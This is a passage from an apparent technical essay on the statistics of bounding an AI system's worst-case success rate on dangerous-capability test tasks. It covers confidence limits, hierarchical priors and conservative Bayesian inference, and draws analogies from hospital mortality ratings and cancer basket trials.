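The largest of the twenty 95% limits needs no correction for the number of tasks, although statisticians usually make one because at least one of twenty limits will often be too low. The evaluator does not know which task has the highest true rate, but the test results don't affect which one it is. The largest limit is at least as high as the limit for that task, so it can be below the highest task rate only when that task's own limit is too low, which happens in at most 5% of repeated tests. The other nineteen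 limits can only raise the reported figure.

The argument works for any number of tasks, and does not require their results to be independent of each other. Twenty tasks with 128 failures each would give a limit of 2.3%, the same as for one task. (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this single-task limit, about 3/128, for problems that a language model never solves in 128 attempts.)

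Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, apply the same reasoning in medicine to a lower bound on a minimum. A treatment's benefit can depend on how outcomes such as hospital stays and quality of life are ranked, and clinical teams may disagree about the ranking. To bound the smallest benefit under any acceptable ranking, Li and colleagues report the smallest of the ordinary lower limits, without correcting for the number of limits. They trace the reasoning to the *intersection-union* principle, which Berger set out in 1982. In their simulations, limits with nominal coverage of 97.5% had actual coverage between 97.4% and 99.4%.

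They also simulated an analyst who tests only one ranking, chosen in advance. When that ranking favoured the treatment but another did not, the analyst found a benefit in 20% of trials with 150 patients per group and in 37% with 300. The finding was right for the chosen ranking but would mislead anyone who applied it to all the rankings. An evaluator makes the same mistake by presenting the bound for one named task as a bound on the highest rate.

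The uncorrected limit is more cautious than necessary when several tasks have similar high rates. If one task has a rate of 26% and the other nineteen are impossible, the limit is too low in 4.9% of tests. If two tasks have a rate of 26%, the limit is too low only when the model fails all ten attempts at both, which happens in 0.24% of tests.

#### The part that comes from the model

As with a single task, no method can give an upper bound below 25.9% after case A and keep 95% coverage for every possible set of task rates, because the system might have a rate just above the reported bound on one task and zero on the rest.

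So if a pooled bound on the highest tested rate is below the unpooled 25.9%, the difference comes from the model and the prior. With a Beta(1, b) population, this happens when b is more than about 9.9, which means an assumed mean below about 9%. Beta(1, 9) gives 27.0%, slightly looser than the bound without pooling. Beta(1, 99) gives 5.3%, but a system with a 10% rate on one task and zero on the others would produce case A 35% of the time, and the bound would then be wrong. A bound as low as 5.3% is justified only if the evaluator has good reasons, beyond the 200 attempts, to consider such a system improbable.

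#### Independent flat priors

Fixing a flat prior for each task also avoids borrowing between tasks. It gives a bound of 23.8% for one named task, close to the exact limit of 25.9%, but a bound of 41.9% on the highest rate among the tested tasks.

The reason is that twenty independent flat priors imply, before any test, a 95% probability that the system's success rate is above 86% on at least one of the twenty tasks. Ten failures at each task greatly reduce this probability, but every task keeps a small chance of a high rate, and these chances add up across the twenty tasks. Each task has a 3.7% posterior probability of a rate above 25.9%, so the probability that at least one task has a rate above 25.9% is 53%.

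The exact limit does not use such a sum. It is based on how often the method would fail under each possible set of true rates. If many tasks had rates near 26%, the system would almost certainly succeed on some of them, and the limit would rise. A prior that treats the tasks as unrelated is therefore not neutral when the evaluator cares about the maximum, even if it looks harmless for each task separately.

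### When a correction is necessary

An evaluator who wants twenty separate limits that all hold at once in 95% of tests has to correct for the number of tasks. If the results on different tasks are independent, each limit needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%. For a task with ten failures in ten attempts, the limit is then 1 − 0.00256^(1/10), or 44.9%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among the tasks, does not require independence and gives 45.1%.

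The looser limits allow the evaluator to choose tasks after seeing the results. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction for this purpose in privacy audits, where an auditor computes exact binomial limits for a fixed list of thresholds. Because all the limits hold jointly, the auditor can choose the most favourable threshold afterwards. Each limit becomes looser as the list grows.

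In case B, for example, the uncorrected limit supports the claim that no task has a rate above 60.7%, but not the claim that the nineteen tasks without successes all have rates below 25.9%, because the test results determined which tasks belong to that group. If every task had a true rate of 30%, there would be a 44% chance of at least one task with ten straight failures, and an evaluator would then be wrong to claim that all such tasks have rates below 25.9%. The largest of the twenty tasks' limits would hardly ever be too low, because successes on other tasks would raise it.

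Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this problem for surveys of species or genetic mutations. They bound the highest probability among the categories that a survey has not yet found, which corresponds to the highest success rate among the tasks that the system has not yet solved. With M categories, n samples and a permitted error of α, a simple limit is ln(M/α)/n. For twenty tasks and ten attempts, this gives 60%, a rough approximation to the exact formula's 45.1%, but the two converge as n grows. They warn that counting only the categories still missing at the end, instead of all M, reduces coverage.

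In case A, the limit is 25.9% for a set of tasks fixed in advance and 44.9% for "whichever tasks the system fails", although both sets contain the same twenty tasks. The second limit is higher because it must also hold in tests where the system solves some tasks and the evaluator leaves them out. If an evaluator drops a solved task after the test because it now seems too easy or unrepresentative, the 25.9% limit is no longer guaranteed, even if the system failed every remaining task.

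### Tasks that nobody has tested

The limit without pooling applies only to the tested tasks. The system could have a success rate of 100% on an untested task, whatever its results on the twenty tested ones. If the evaluator drew the tasks at random from a large pool, case A implies with 95% confidence that the system would succeed at least once in ten attempts on no more than 13.9% of the pool. This limits how common solvable tasks are, but not the system's success rate on them. Putting a bound below 100% on the highest rate among untested tasks requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution of success rates in the population.

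Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, attempted a similar forecast for harmful requests, where each query corresponds to a task. They define *worst-query risk* as the highest probability of the harmful behaviour for any single query among n new ones. For four models, they used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. Their main method extrapolates from the ten highest results, and 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

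These are point forecasts, not 95% bounds. The method estimates the value that one query in n exceeds, and the highest of n new queries will often be above it. In the example with Beta(1, 9), one task in twenty has a rate above 28.3%, and the chance that at least one of twenty new tasks does is 64%. A 95% bound for twenty new tasks is the rate that one task in 390 exceeds, which is 48.5%. Jones and colleagues' method gave forecasts that were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation results. They note that underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers a false sense of security.

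## Choosing a prior when every attempt has failed

In case A, the model fails all 200 attempts. An evaluator making an inability argument hopes for this result, but it provides very little information about how much the tasks differ in success rate. The upper bound therefore depends heavily on the hyperprior, and some well-known hyperpriors give no valid answer.

### The likelihood of all-zero data

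In the urn model, after i straight failures at a task, the chance of another failure is (r(1 − μ) + i)/(r + i). Multiplying these chances over n attempts gives the probability that one task yields no success. For k tasks, the evaluator raises the product to the power k:

L(μ, r) = { [r(1 − μ)]/r × [r(1 − μ) + 1]/(r + 1) × … × [r(1 − μ) + n − 1]/(r + n − 1) }^k.

The first fraction equals 1 − μ for every r. As r approaches zero, all the other fractions approach 1, so L approaches (1 − μ)^k. Tasks are all-or-nothing in this limit, so further attempts at a task add no information after the first failure. As r grows without limit, every fraction approaches 1 − μ, so L approaches (1 − μ)^(nk). Tasks are identical in this limit, so each of the nk attempts contributes a factor of 1 − μ.

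With a mean of 5%, the probability of case A is 36% if tasks are all-or-nothing and about one in 29,000 if they are identical. With a mean of 0.01%, these probabilities rise to 99.8% and 98.0%. As μ approaches zero, L approaches 1 for every r. A low enough mean therefore makes the failures almost certain whether or not the tasks are alike, and further failures would not help the evaluator determine which is the case.

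### Identical tasks and all-or-nothing tasks

Suppose the evaluator gives μ a uniform prior, so that every mean from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If the tasks are identical, the posterior for μ after case A is Beta(1, 201), and its 95% upper bound is 1.5%. This bound holds for every task, tested or untested, because they all have the same success rate.

If the tasks are all-or-nothing, the posterior is Beta(1, 21). Each new task is now solvable with probability μ, and the chance that none of the next M tasks is solvable is

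E[(1 − μ)^M | data] = (k + 1)/(k + M + 1).

For twenty tested tasks and twenty new ones, this probability is 21/41, which leaves a 20/41 (about 49%) chance that the model would solve at least one of the new tasks every time it tried. This calculation uses the same failures and the same prior on μ as before, but a different assumption about r.

The number of attempts per task, n, does not appear in this formula, so even a million attempts at each of the twenty tasks would leave the figure at 49%. Testing 100 tasks would lower it to 17%, and lowering it to 5% would take 379 tasks. An evaluator limited to 200 attempts could attempt each of 200 tasks once, which gives 9%. But a single failure hardly limits the success rate on that individual task, since the exact upper limit after one failure is 95%.

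#### Values of r in between

The next table gives 95% posterior upper bounds after case A for several fixed values of r, again with a uniform prior on μ. The last column is the probability of case A, averaged over that prior.

| r | Bound on highest of 20 tested | Bound on highest of 20 untested | Probability of case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 4% | Practically 100% | 3.8% |
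| 2 | 12% | 62% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 9% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Unlimited | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

For untested tasks, the bound falls steadily as r grows. For tested tasks, it rises from zero to about 12% and then falls again. When r is near zero, a single failure is enough to put a task's estimated success rate near zero. When r is very large, failures at the other nineteen tasks lower the bound for the twentieth as much as its own failures do. In the middle range, both effects are weaker, so a task could still have a moderate success rate despite its own ten failures and those at the other tasks. An evaluator therefore cannot ensure a cautious bound by choosing either extreme. A tiny r, which looks like a refusal to pool, gives the most cautious bound for untested tasks but the least cautious one for tested tasks.

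The ratio of almost ten to one in the last column, in favour of all-or-nothing tasks over identical ones, comes from the uniform prior, which puts 99% of its weight on means above 1%. With means that high, 200 straight failures are much more likely if most of them are repetitions of the same twenty facts. For an evaluator who was already confident that μ was below 0.01%, the ratio would be close to one.

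### Hyperpriors that give no valid posterior

A prior is *improper* if its total weight is infinite. Researchers use such priors to avoid favouring particular values, and the posterior can still be valid if the data make the total weight finite. Tak and Morris worked out when this happens in the beta-binomial model.

The standard textbook's hyperprior has a density proportional to r^(−1.5), which has infinite weight near r = 0. All-zero data do not reduce this weight to a finite amount, because for any given μ the likelihood is at least (1 − μ)^(nk) at every r. The posterior therefore also has infinite weight, so it has no percentiles and gives no upper bound. The same is true unless at least one task is *mixed*, meaning that it has both successes and failures. A mixed result would remove the excess weight because it is nearly impossible when r is close to zero.

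A second problem is that a flat prior on the log-odds of μ puts infinite weight near both 0 and 1. Case A removes the infinite weight near 1, but the likelihood approaches 1 as μ approaches 0, so the infinite weight near 0 remains. Tak and Morris prove that a proper prior on r does not fix this. When no task has both successes and failures, a flat prior on the log-odds gives a valid posterior only if at least one task had only successes and at least one had only failures.

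Fitting software may return numbers anyway. If an evaluator assumes identical tasks and makes the flat prior usable by excluding means below one in a million, the upper bound after case A is about 0.3%. Moving the cut-off to one in a billion lowers it to 0.2%. The uniform prior gave 1.5%, so a technical setting has made the system look several times safer without any new evidence.

Experienced statisticians have made these mistakes. Kahn and Raftery, who helped develop the regression version of the model, used a prior on r proportional to 1/r. Its total weight over large r is infinite, and the likelihood there approaches a positive constant, so Tak and Morris conclude that this prior never gives a valid posterior, whatever the data.

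Tak and Morris also object to the condition in the textbook by Gelman and colleagues, which requires at least one mixed task for the r^(−1.5) hyperprior. They argue that two are necessary. Their counterexample has a single mixed task, which leaves a density proportional to r^(−0.5) near r = 0, and they state that its integral there is infinite. The integral is in fact finite, since from 0 to a small value c it equals 2√c. The textbook's condition is therefore correct for its hyperprior, and case B, with one mixed task, has a valid posterior. Two mixed tasks are necessary for the steeper density r^(−2). Case A fails under either condition because it has no mixed tasks.

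### When plug-in estimates collapse

The plug-in method fails in a different way. The likelihood of all-zero data reaches its maximum of 1 at μ = 0 for every r, so the estimate of μ is zero and the estimate of r is arbitrary. Plugging in these estimates sets every task's success rate to exactly zero, which gives an upper bound of 0% for both tested and untested tasks. An evaluator would get this same bound from ten failed attempts at one task as from ten million.

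The related collapse mentioned earlier, in which the estimate of r becomes infinite, can happen even when some attempts succeed. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) addressed it in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, a study of AI agents that improve by writing themselves instructions, called skills. For each benchmark task, they fitted a beta distribution to the success rates of 100 different skills, so skills take the role that tasks usually have in these models. They capped the concentration at 100 to keep the fitted distribution from shrinking to a single point, and repeated the analysis with caps of 30 and 300 and with no cap.

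Their main quantity was the expected success rate of the best of K skills. To see how much of it was an artefact, they simulated 100 equally good skills, each with the real skills' average success rate of about 49%. The method should have put the best simulated skill at 49%, but it gave 58% with a cap of 100 and 64% with a cap of 30. A cap builds some differences between skills into the model, so the method overstates the maximum when there are none, which is better for a safety bound than understating it.

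The real skills did better than the simulated ones at every cap, but the size of the lead varied:

| Cap on the concentration | Lead of the best real skill over the best simulated one |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points |
| 300 | 4.8 points |
| None | 6.4 points |

The lead was clear at caps of 100 and above, so Zeng and colleagues could conclude that some skills were better than others, but the size of the advantage depended on the cap they chose. A cap on r would not fix the plug-in method in case A, because the estimate of μ would still be zero.

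### An audit of common proper priors

A proper hyperprior always gives a valid posterior, but the result may still depend mostly on the prior. Two published hyperpriors for r show how much. The Stan tutorial's density, r^(−2.5), applies only above r = 1 and is therefore proper. The other has a density proportional to (1 + r)^(−2), and Tak and Morris trace its use to papers from 1988 and 1999. It makes every shrinkage factor from 0 to 1 equally plausible for a task with one attempt. With a uniform prior on μ, case A gives these bounds:

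| Hyperprior for r | Prior probability that r is below 1 | Highest of 20 tested | Highest of 20 untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| r^(−2.5), above 1 only | 0% | About 12% | Above 70% |
| (1 + r)^(−2) | 50% | About 9% | Above 99.9% |

The first prior gives the higher, and so more cautious, upper bound for tested tasks, and the second does so for untested tasks, as the earlier table suggests.

The first hyperprior also rules out the values of r that the rough calculations from real tests gave, about 0.13 for code editing and 0.8 for InterCode CTF. An evaluator who expects similar values should not use this hyperprior, even though its bound for new tasks looks more useful.

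#### The HiBayES priors

An evaluator who reuses the GAIA priors of Luettgau and colleagues for a test with no successes should examine the mean, the spread of task effects and the beta layer separately.

If the Normal(0, 1) prior on the overall mean were the only prior for the common rate of identical tasks, the upper bound after case A would be about 3.6%, compared with 1.5% under the uniform prior, an error on the cautious side.

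The prior on the spread of the task effects is more worrying. The log-odds of a 1% success rate are −4.60 and those of a 30% rate are −0.85, a difference of 3.75. If the standard deviation of the task effects is 0.5, a task with a 30% rate is about 7.5 standard deviations above the centre of a population centred on 1%. Under a normal distribution, the probability that a task has a rate at least that high is about three in a hundred trillion. The HalfNormal(0.5) prior allows larger standard deviations, but it gives a probability of less than one in 5,000 to a standard deviation of 1.9 or more, which would put the task within two standard deviations of the centre.

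The beta layer makes up for much of this. If the predicted rate is 1% and the concentration φ is 10, about 0.1% of actual rates are above 30%. Averaging over the prior on φ, which allows much smaller values, raises that share to about 0.4%. The full model therefore allows for an exceptional task, but almost entirely through φ. An evaluator who copies the HalfNormal(0.5) prior into a model without the beta layer removes most of that possibility, and when every attempt has failed, there are no observed successes to correct the estimate.

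### Checking the maximum before the test

Luettgau and colleagues recommend *prior predictive checks*, in which the evaluator simulates from the priors before fitting the model to see whether the results look reasonable. They also advise mildly informative priors that data can overturn. Prior predictive checks are particularly useful here if the evaluator looks at the highest task success rate, because a prior can produce reasonable average rates but unreasonable highest rates.

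The earlier sampling recipe for untested tasks also works here, with μ and r drawn from the hyperprior instead of the posterior. A uniform prior on μ with the Stan tutorial's prior on r implies a probability of about 90% that the highest of twenty rates is above 50%. The fixed population Beta(1, 99), as before, implies a 95% probability that the highest rate is below 5.8%. Most evaluators would hesitate to defend either statement about a new AI system. It is much better to discover this before the test, because changing the prior afterwards may look like an attempt to reach a particular conclusion.

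The check shows an evaluator what the prior assumes, but not whether the assumption is true. Two people may both be satisfied with their simulations and still get bounds that differ by a factor of ten. So an evaluator with no successes should publish the bound for a grid of hyperpriors, as Zeng and colleagues did for their caps, not just for the one they prefer. The grid should vary the priors on both μ and r, and it should report tested and untested tasks separately because they respond to r in opposite ways. A reader can then see which assumptions the safety claim depends on. If only the populations with r above 100 give an acceptable bound, the claim depends on the tasks being nearly identical, and the evaluator has to defend that assumption.

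### Ranges of priors

*Imprecise probability* is a formal version of the grid, in which the evaluator specifies a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest posterior results across the set. For a coin that lands heads in 3 of 10 flips, Beta(a, b) priors with a and b each between 1 and 3 give posterior means from 29% to 43%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to a hierarchical beta-binomial model called HIP-LLM. The groups in their model are subdomains, such as basic Python programming, each containing many questions. They use

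μ ~ Beta(a, b) and r ~ Gamma(c, d),

where the mean of the gamma distribution is c/d, and they give a range for each of the four numbers. In their main experiments, a and b run from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. The prior mean of r can therefore be anywhere from 0.04 to 25.

The tests of the method used four language models with coding and reading questions. Changing the ranges of a and b mainly shifted the estimated overall reliability, while changing those of c and d mainly affected the width of the band of possible results, with d having the stronger effect. These tests involved estimating a weighted average over thousands of questions with plenty of correct and incorrect answers, which is a much easier problem than case A.

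If an evaluator applied their ranges to case A, with tasks as the groups, the lower end of the range for r would imply that the model almost always solves or almost always fails any given task. The chance that it would reliably solve at least one of twenty new tasks would then be between 38% (a = 1, b = 12) and 99.9% (a = 12, b = 1). This wide range accurately reflects the evaluator's uncertainty, but it does not support an inability argument. To get a useful bound, the evaluator would have to narrow the ranges for the parameters and justify doing so.

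Narrowing the priors is easy to get wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an assessor who believes a model's reliability is between 80% and 90%, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. They translate this into values of a from 8 to 18, b from 2 to 4, and a mean for r of 30 to 100. But a = 8 with b = 4 gives a prior mean of only 67%, below the stated range. More seriously, r describes how alike the groups are, while a + b expresses how sure the assessor is about their mean. An evaluator who followed this example would turn confidence about the average into an assumption that the tasks hardly differ. With ten attempts per task, the shrinkage factor would be between 75% and 91%.

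A search for the extremes can also miss them. The range in the published table for the coin example, 31% to 38%, leaves out the most extreme combinations of a and b. In the experiments, the researchers sampled 160 combinations of the four numbers for each domain, and a sample can easily miss the corners where the highest bound lies. Someone who needs an upper bound should compute the corners directly or search for the maximum.

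### The worst prior consistent with a belief

*Conservative Bayesian inference* comes from software reliability, where engineers often must assess a system that has never failed in testing. It lets someone who cannot defend a complete prior state just one belief about the failure rate that they can defend. A theorem then identifies which prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion.

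Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for self-driving cars, in which the event to avoid is a fatal accident. For dangerous capabilities, the event to avoid is the AI system's success at a task. Suppose an evaluator believes with probability θ that the task rate is at most ε. After n straight failures, the lowest possible posterior probability that the rate is at most p, for p above ε, is

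θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The worst prior has only two possible rates. It puts probability θ on ε, because ε makes the observed failures less likely than any other rate consistent with the belief. The remaining probability goes just above p, since the rates there are the hardest for a test to rule out of all those that would make the claim false.

If the evaluator is 90% sure that the rate on a task is at most 1%, ten failures give a 95% upper bound of 8.1%. The bound is 15.3% if the evaluator is 80% sure, and 26.2% if 50% sure. The last is slightly looser than the exact upper limit of 25.9%, which uses no prior belief. No amount of testing can bring the bound below 1%, because the evaluator has stated no confidence in any lower figure.

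Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. A classical analysis requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million such miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The method's advantage over a complete prior is that the assessor does not have to invent the rest of the distribution, which can strongly affect the conclusion when there are no failures.

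#### Conservative for one claim only

The worst prior depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the worst prior for one quantity, such as an upper bound on the failure rate, to calculate another, such as the expected failure rate. The result will be too optimistic, because some other prior is worse for the second quantity. In Case A, for example, an r near zero is the least favourable assumption for untested tasks but the most favourable for tested ones.

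Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the same point and describe the method's caution as relative, not absolute. They also distinguish it from robust Bayesian analysis, which uses the highest and lowest results to show how sensitive the answer is, whereas conservative inference is used only to check whether the worst result is acceptable.

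Salako and Muhammad consider software that runs only when needed, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, and ask how many successful runs would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. An evaluator could use the same calculation to predict whether an attacker's next 46 attempts will all fail. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the answer is 4,602 runs. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The answer rises to 46,861 runs.

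The tenfold increase comes from the last of these ranges, which contains 99.99% of the probability. A uniform prior spreads this probability over all the higher rates, most of which a few successful runs would rule out. The worst prior puts it all at a rate of about 0.024%, which is high enough to pose a risk over the next 46 runs but low enough to remain plausible after thousands of tests. The shape of a prior between the points that an assessor has considered can therefore account for nine-tenths of the testing.

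#### Applied to the highest task rate

The same reasoning extends to the highest of several rates. Suppose that before case A, the evaluator is 90% sure that all twenty task rates are at most 1%. The worst prior that fits this belief allows two possibilities. In the first, all twenty rates are exactly 1%, and the probability of 200 failures is 0.99^200, or 13%. In the second, one rate is just above the proposed bound, p, and the other nineteen are zero, so the probability of 200 failures is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound on the highest rate is then 24.1%, hardly better than the 25.9% available without any prior belief.

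A test in which every attempt fails can even lower the evaluator's confidence in the original belief. Under the worst prior for that belief, the probability that all twenty rates are at most 1% drops from 90% to 57%. More attempts at the same tasks would not lower the bound much, and never below 18.2%, because twenty tasks with rates of exactly 1% are as likely to produce no successes as one task with a rate of 18.2%.

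Few evaluators would find this prior plausible, because someone who thinks all the rates are below 1% probably thinks most of them are far below it. But conservative inference uses only what the evaluator has stated, and the stated belief does not include that. If the evaluator can defend 90% confidence that all twenty rates are at most 0.1%, the bound after case A falls from 24.1% to 9.0%.

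## When tasks may be pooled

After case A, an evaluator who reports a bound below 25.9% on the highest tested rate is relying on a belief about the tasks as well as on the 200 failures. Conservative inference requires the evaluator to state that belief. A hierarchical model instead derives much of it from the results on other tasks, which is justified only if four premises hold:

1. The tasks are exchangeable.
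2. Once μ and r are fixed, the task rates are independent of one another.
3. Attempts at a task are independent and have a constant success rate.
4. The tested tasks come from the same population as the tasks that the claim is about.

The exact upper limit for a tested task requires only the premise about attempts. A pooled bound on the tested tasks also requires exchangeability and independent task rates, and a pooled bound on untested tasks requires all four premises.

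### Known differences in difficulty

Exchangeable tasks don't have to be equally hard. A mix of very easy and very hard tasks is exchangeable to someone who can't tell which are which. But designers often build test suites to cover a range of difficulty and label the tasks by difficulty. Anyone who has read the labels expects higher success rates on the easy tasks, so the tasks aren't exchangeable to them.

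Suppose that experience with similar systems suggests a mean success rate of 20% for ten easy tasks and 1% for ten hard ones, with r = 20 in both groups. After ten failures at an easy task, the estimate is 13.3%. If the evaluator ignores the difficulty labels and shrinks every task towards the overall mean of 10.5% with the same r, the estimate falls to 7.0%. For a hard task with ten failures, the estimate rises from 0.7% to 7.0%. Ignoring the labels therefore understates the rate on the tasks that the system is most likely to solve.

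If the designers wanted a wide range of difficulty, the success rates will probably vary widely and the fitted r will be small. That value partly reflects the designers' choices, so it may not apply to tasks that somebody else collects.

### Shared skills and shared faults

Task rates can depend on each other even when the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher rate on one task than on another. If four hacking tasks all require the same kind of exploit, a system that learns that exploit may improve on all four. The hierarchical model would count them as four separate pieces of evidence about the population.

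As calculated earlier, if the twenty tasks in case A are a random sample from a large pool, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the system would succeed within ten attempts on at most 13.9% of the pool. Now suppose the sample consists of five randomly chosen skills with four tasks each, and that the system succeeds on either all or none of the tasks requiring a given skill. The evaluator then has only five independent results, and the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45.1%.

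A shared fault can be worse, because more testing does not reveal it. Imagine an evaluator who initially sees a 20% chance that the system is capable enough to be practically certain of at least one success in 200 attempts. The evaluator also sees a 5% chance that a broken tool will make every attempt fail. After case A, the probability that the system is capable is

(0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) = 1.2%.

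A million more failures with the same tool would leave it at 1.2%. Including a task the system is known to be able to solve would be more useful, because a success there would rule out a fault that blocks every task, though not one that affects only some tasks, such as the missing internet access that may have affected the harder InterCode challenges.

### One prompt for every attempt

Evaluators commonly use the same prompt and scaffold for all attempts at a task. If the prompt raises or lowers the success rate, it does so for every attempt.

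Suppose that with one in four prompts, a system succeeds in 40% of attempts at a task, and with the others it never succeeds. Its average success rate over prompts is then 10%. If the evaluator picks a new prompt at random for each of ten attempts, the probability that all ten fail is 35%. If the evaluator picks one prompt at random and uses it ten times, the probability is 75%. Even the exact upper limit then applies only to the rate with the chosen prompt, and an attacker can look for a better one.

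Standardizing the tests makes the success rate more constant but narrows the claim it supports. In a part of the joint exercise that tested whether AI agents behave safely, Seah and colleagues used one simple scaffold for all tasks. In some of the original datasets, a language model had simulated the tools, so the same request could get different answers. The testers replaced these tools with fixed, hand-written ones to compare languages consistently. This suited their purpose, but a success rate measured this way applies to only one version of the environment.

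An evaluator who wants a broader claim can spread the attempts over several prompts and scaffolds. Each then gets fewer attempts, which loosens the upper bound on the success rate with the best prompt.

### Hand-picked proxy tasks

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities with proxy tasks that are legal, affordable and possible to grade, not with a random sample of everything an attacker might try. Seah and colleagues, for example, assembled 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information from seven public datasets and one new set. They rewrote some chatbot questions as instructions, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". All the tools were simulated, which prevented real harm but, as the testers acknowledged, made the tests less realistic.

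If an evaluator fits a hierarchical model to a collection like this, the model's "untested tasks" are further tasks that the same people might have chosen in the same way. Real attacks may have higher or lower success rates, and neither more attempts nor a better prior on r can show which, because all the data come from the proxies.

The evaluator can still soundly argue that the model can't do the real activity if the proxy tasks are easier, but has to use knowledge of the tasks to show that they are easier.

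### Death rates at small hospitals

Statisticians have argued for years about exchangeability in hospital death rates, where they have far more data. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, used to report these rates on a website called Hospital Compare. Its model for heart attacks added a patient's risk and a hospital effect to get the log-odds of death, and assumed that all the hospital effects came from one normal distribution. Hospitals correspond to tasks, patients to attempts and deaths to successes. If a hospital had few patients, the model shrank its effect almost all the way to the national mean.

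However, in nearly 3.5 million hospitalizations, Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) found that hospitals with more patients had lower 30-day mortality for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Small hospitals therefore tend to have above-average death rates, and because they also have the least data, Hospital Compare's model shrank their estimates the most toward the average. Using the records of 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) found that the model significantly underestimated average death rates at small hospitals, and that adding each hospital's number of patients significantly improved its predictions.

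#### Checking the estimates in groups

A single small hospital rarely has enough patients to show that its estimated mortality rate is wrong, but hundreds of small hospitals together do. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) fitted several models to two years of heart-attack data and used them to predict deaths over the next six months. The fifth of hospitals with the fewest patients treated 1,302 people in those six months. The researchers matched each of these patients with five similar patients at the busiest hospitals.

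| Deaths within 30 days | Smallest hospitals | Similar patients at the busiest hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with one mean for all hospitals | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with a mean that depends on patient numbers | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The single-mean model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the real gap was 8.5. Over the whole six months, the outcomes were about 900 billion times more probable under the model that used patient numbers. George and colleagues consider the original model's finding of near-average risk at small hospitals a mistake.

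An AI evaluator can do the same check. Ten attempts are too few to show that the estimate for one easy task is too low, but the total number of successes on all the easy tasks may show that their estimates are too low as a group. In case A this check has little power, since every group has a total of zero.

#### The defenders' reply

*Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a report for the agency that runs Medicare, defended hierarchical modelling. A hospital with two heart-attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. The national rate is about 16%, and a hospital's true rate is extremely unlikely to fall outside 5% to 25%, so publishing the observed rate would be misleading. The estimates need some form of stabilization, which will inevitably move those for small hospitals most.

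They also gave three reasons for caution about shrinking small hospitals towards a mean of their own:

- Some small hospitals are good, and a low-volume target would pull their ratings down unfairly.
- A hospital may have few patients because of earlier poor results, so patient numbers are partly a consequence of quality.
- Small hospitals may treat sicker patients in ways that the records do not capture.

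Despite these reservations, the committee gave top priority to evaluating targets that depend on hospital characteristics, such as the number of beds. It also suggested using patient numbers from earlier years. So both sides came to accept that a single national mean might be the wrong target, and they mainly disagreed about what should replace it.

*Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) partly supports the defenders. It compared the two kinds of target for 115,084 patients who had a heart valve replaced at 1,166 hospitals. Among hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, deaths were 1.90 times the number expected for such patients, but the median ratio after ordinary shrinkage was 1.02. Targets based on patient numbers removed this discrepancy. Of 93 very small hospitals with three stars out of five under the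 standard method, 56 dropped to one or two.

Above 25 cases, Medicare's minimum for public reporting at the time, the two methods gave most hospitals the same star rating. Glance and colleagues concluded that the standard method does not distort ratings for these hospitals. But for hospitals with 25 to 49 cases, the observed ratio was still 1.37, compared with a median of 0.98 after ordinary shrinkage. One method can therefore considerably underestimate the death rate even when both give the same star ratings.

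The defenders' case is also stronger for hospitals than for AI tasks. If 95% of hospitals had true rates between 5% and 25%, the standard deviation would be about 5 percentage points and r would be about 50. The rough calculations from code editing and InterCode CTF gave r below 1. Hospitals treating the same condition have much in common, but an evaluator can't assume that twenty hacking tasks do.

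### Cancer drugs and tumour types

In a *basket trial*, researchers give one drug to patients with several types of tumour. Each type may have only ten or twenty patients, so researchers are strongly tempted to pool the response rates. Thall, Wathen and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Bayesian approaches to phase II trials in diseases with multiple subtypes*, proposed a hierarchical model that treats the effects in different subtypes as exchangeable. One of their applications was a trial of imatinib for sarcoma.

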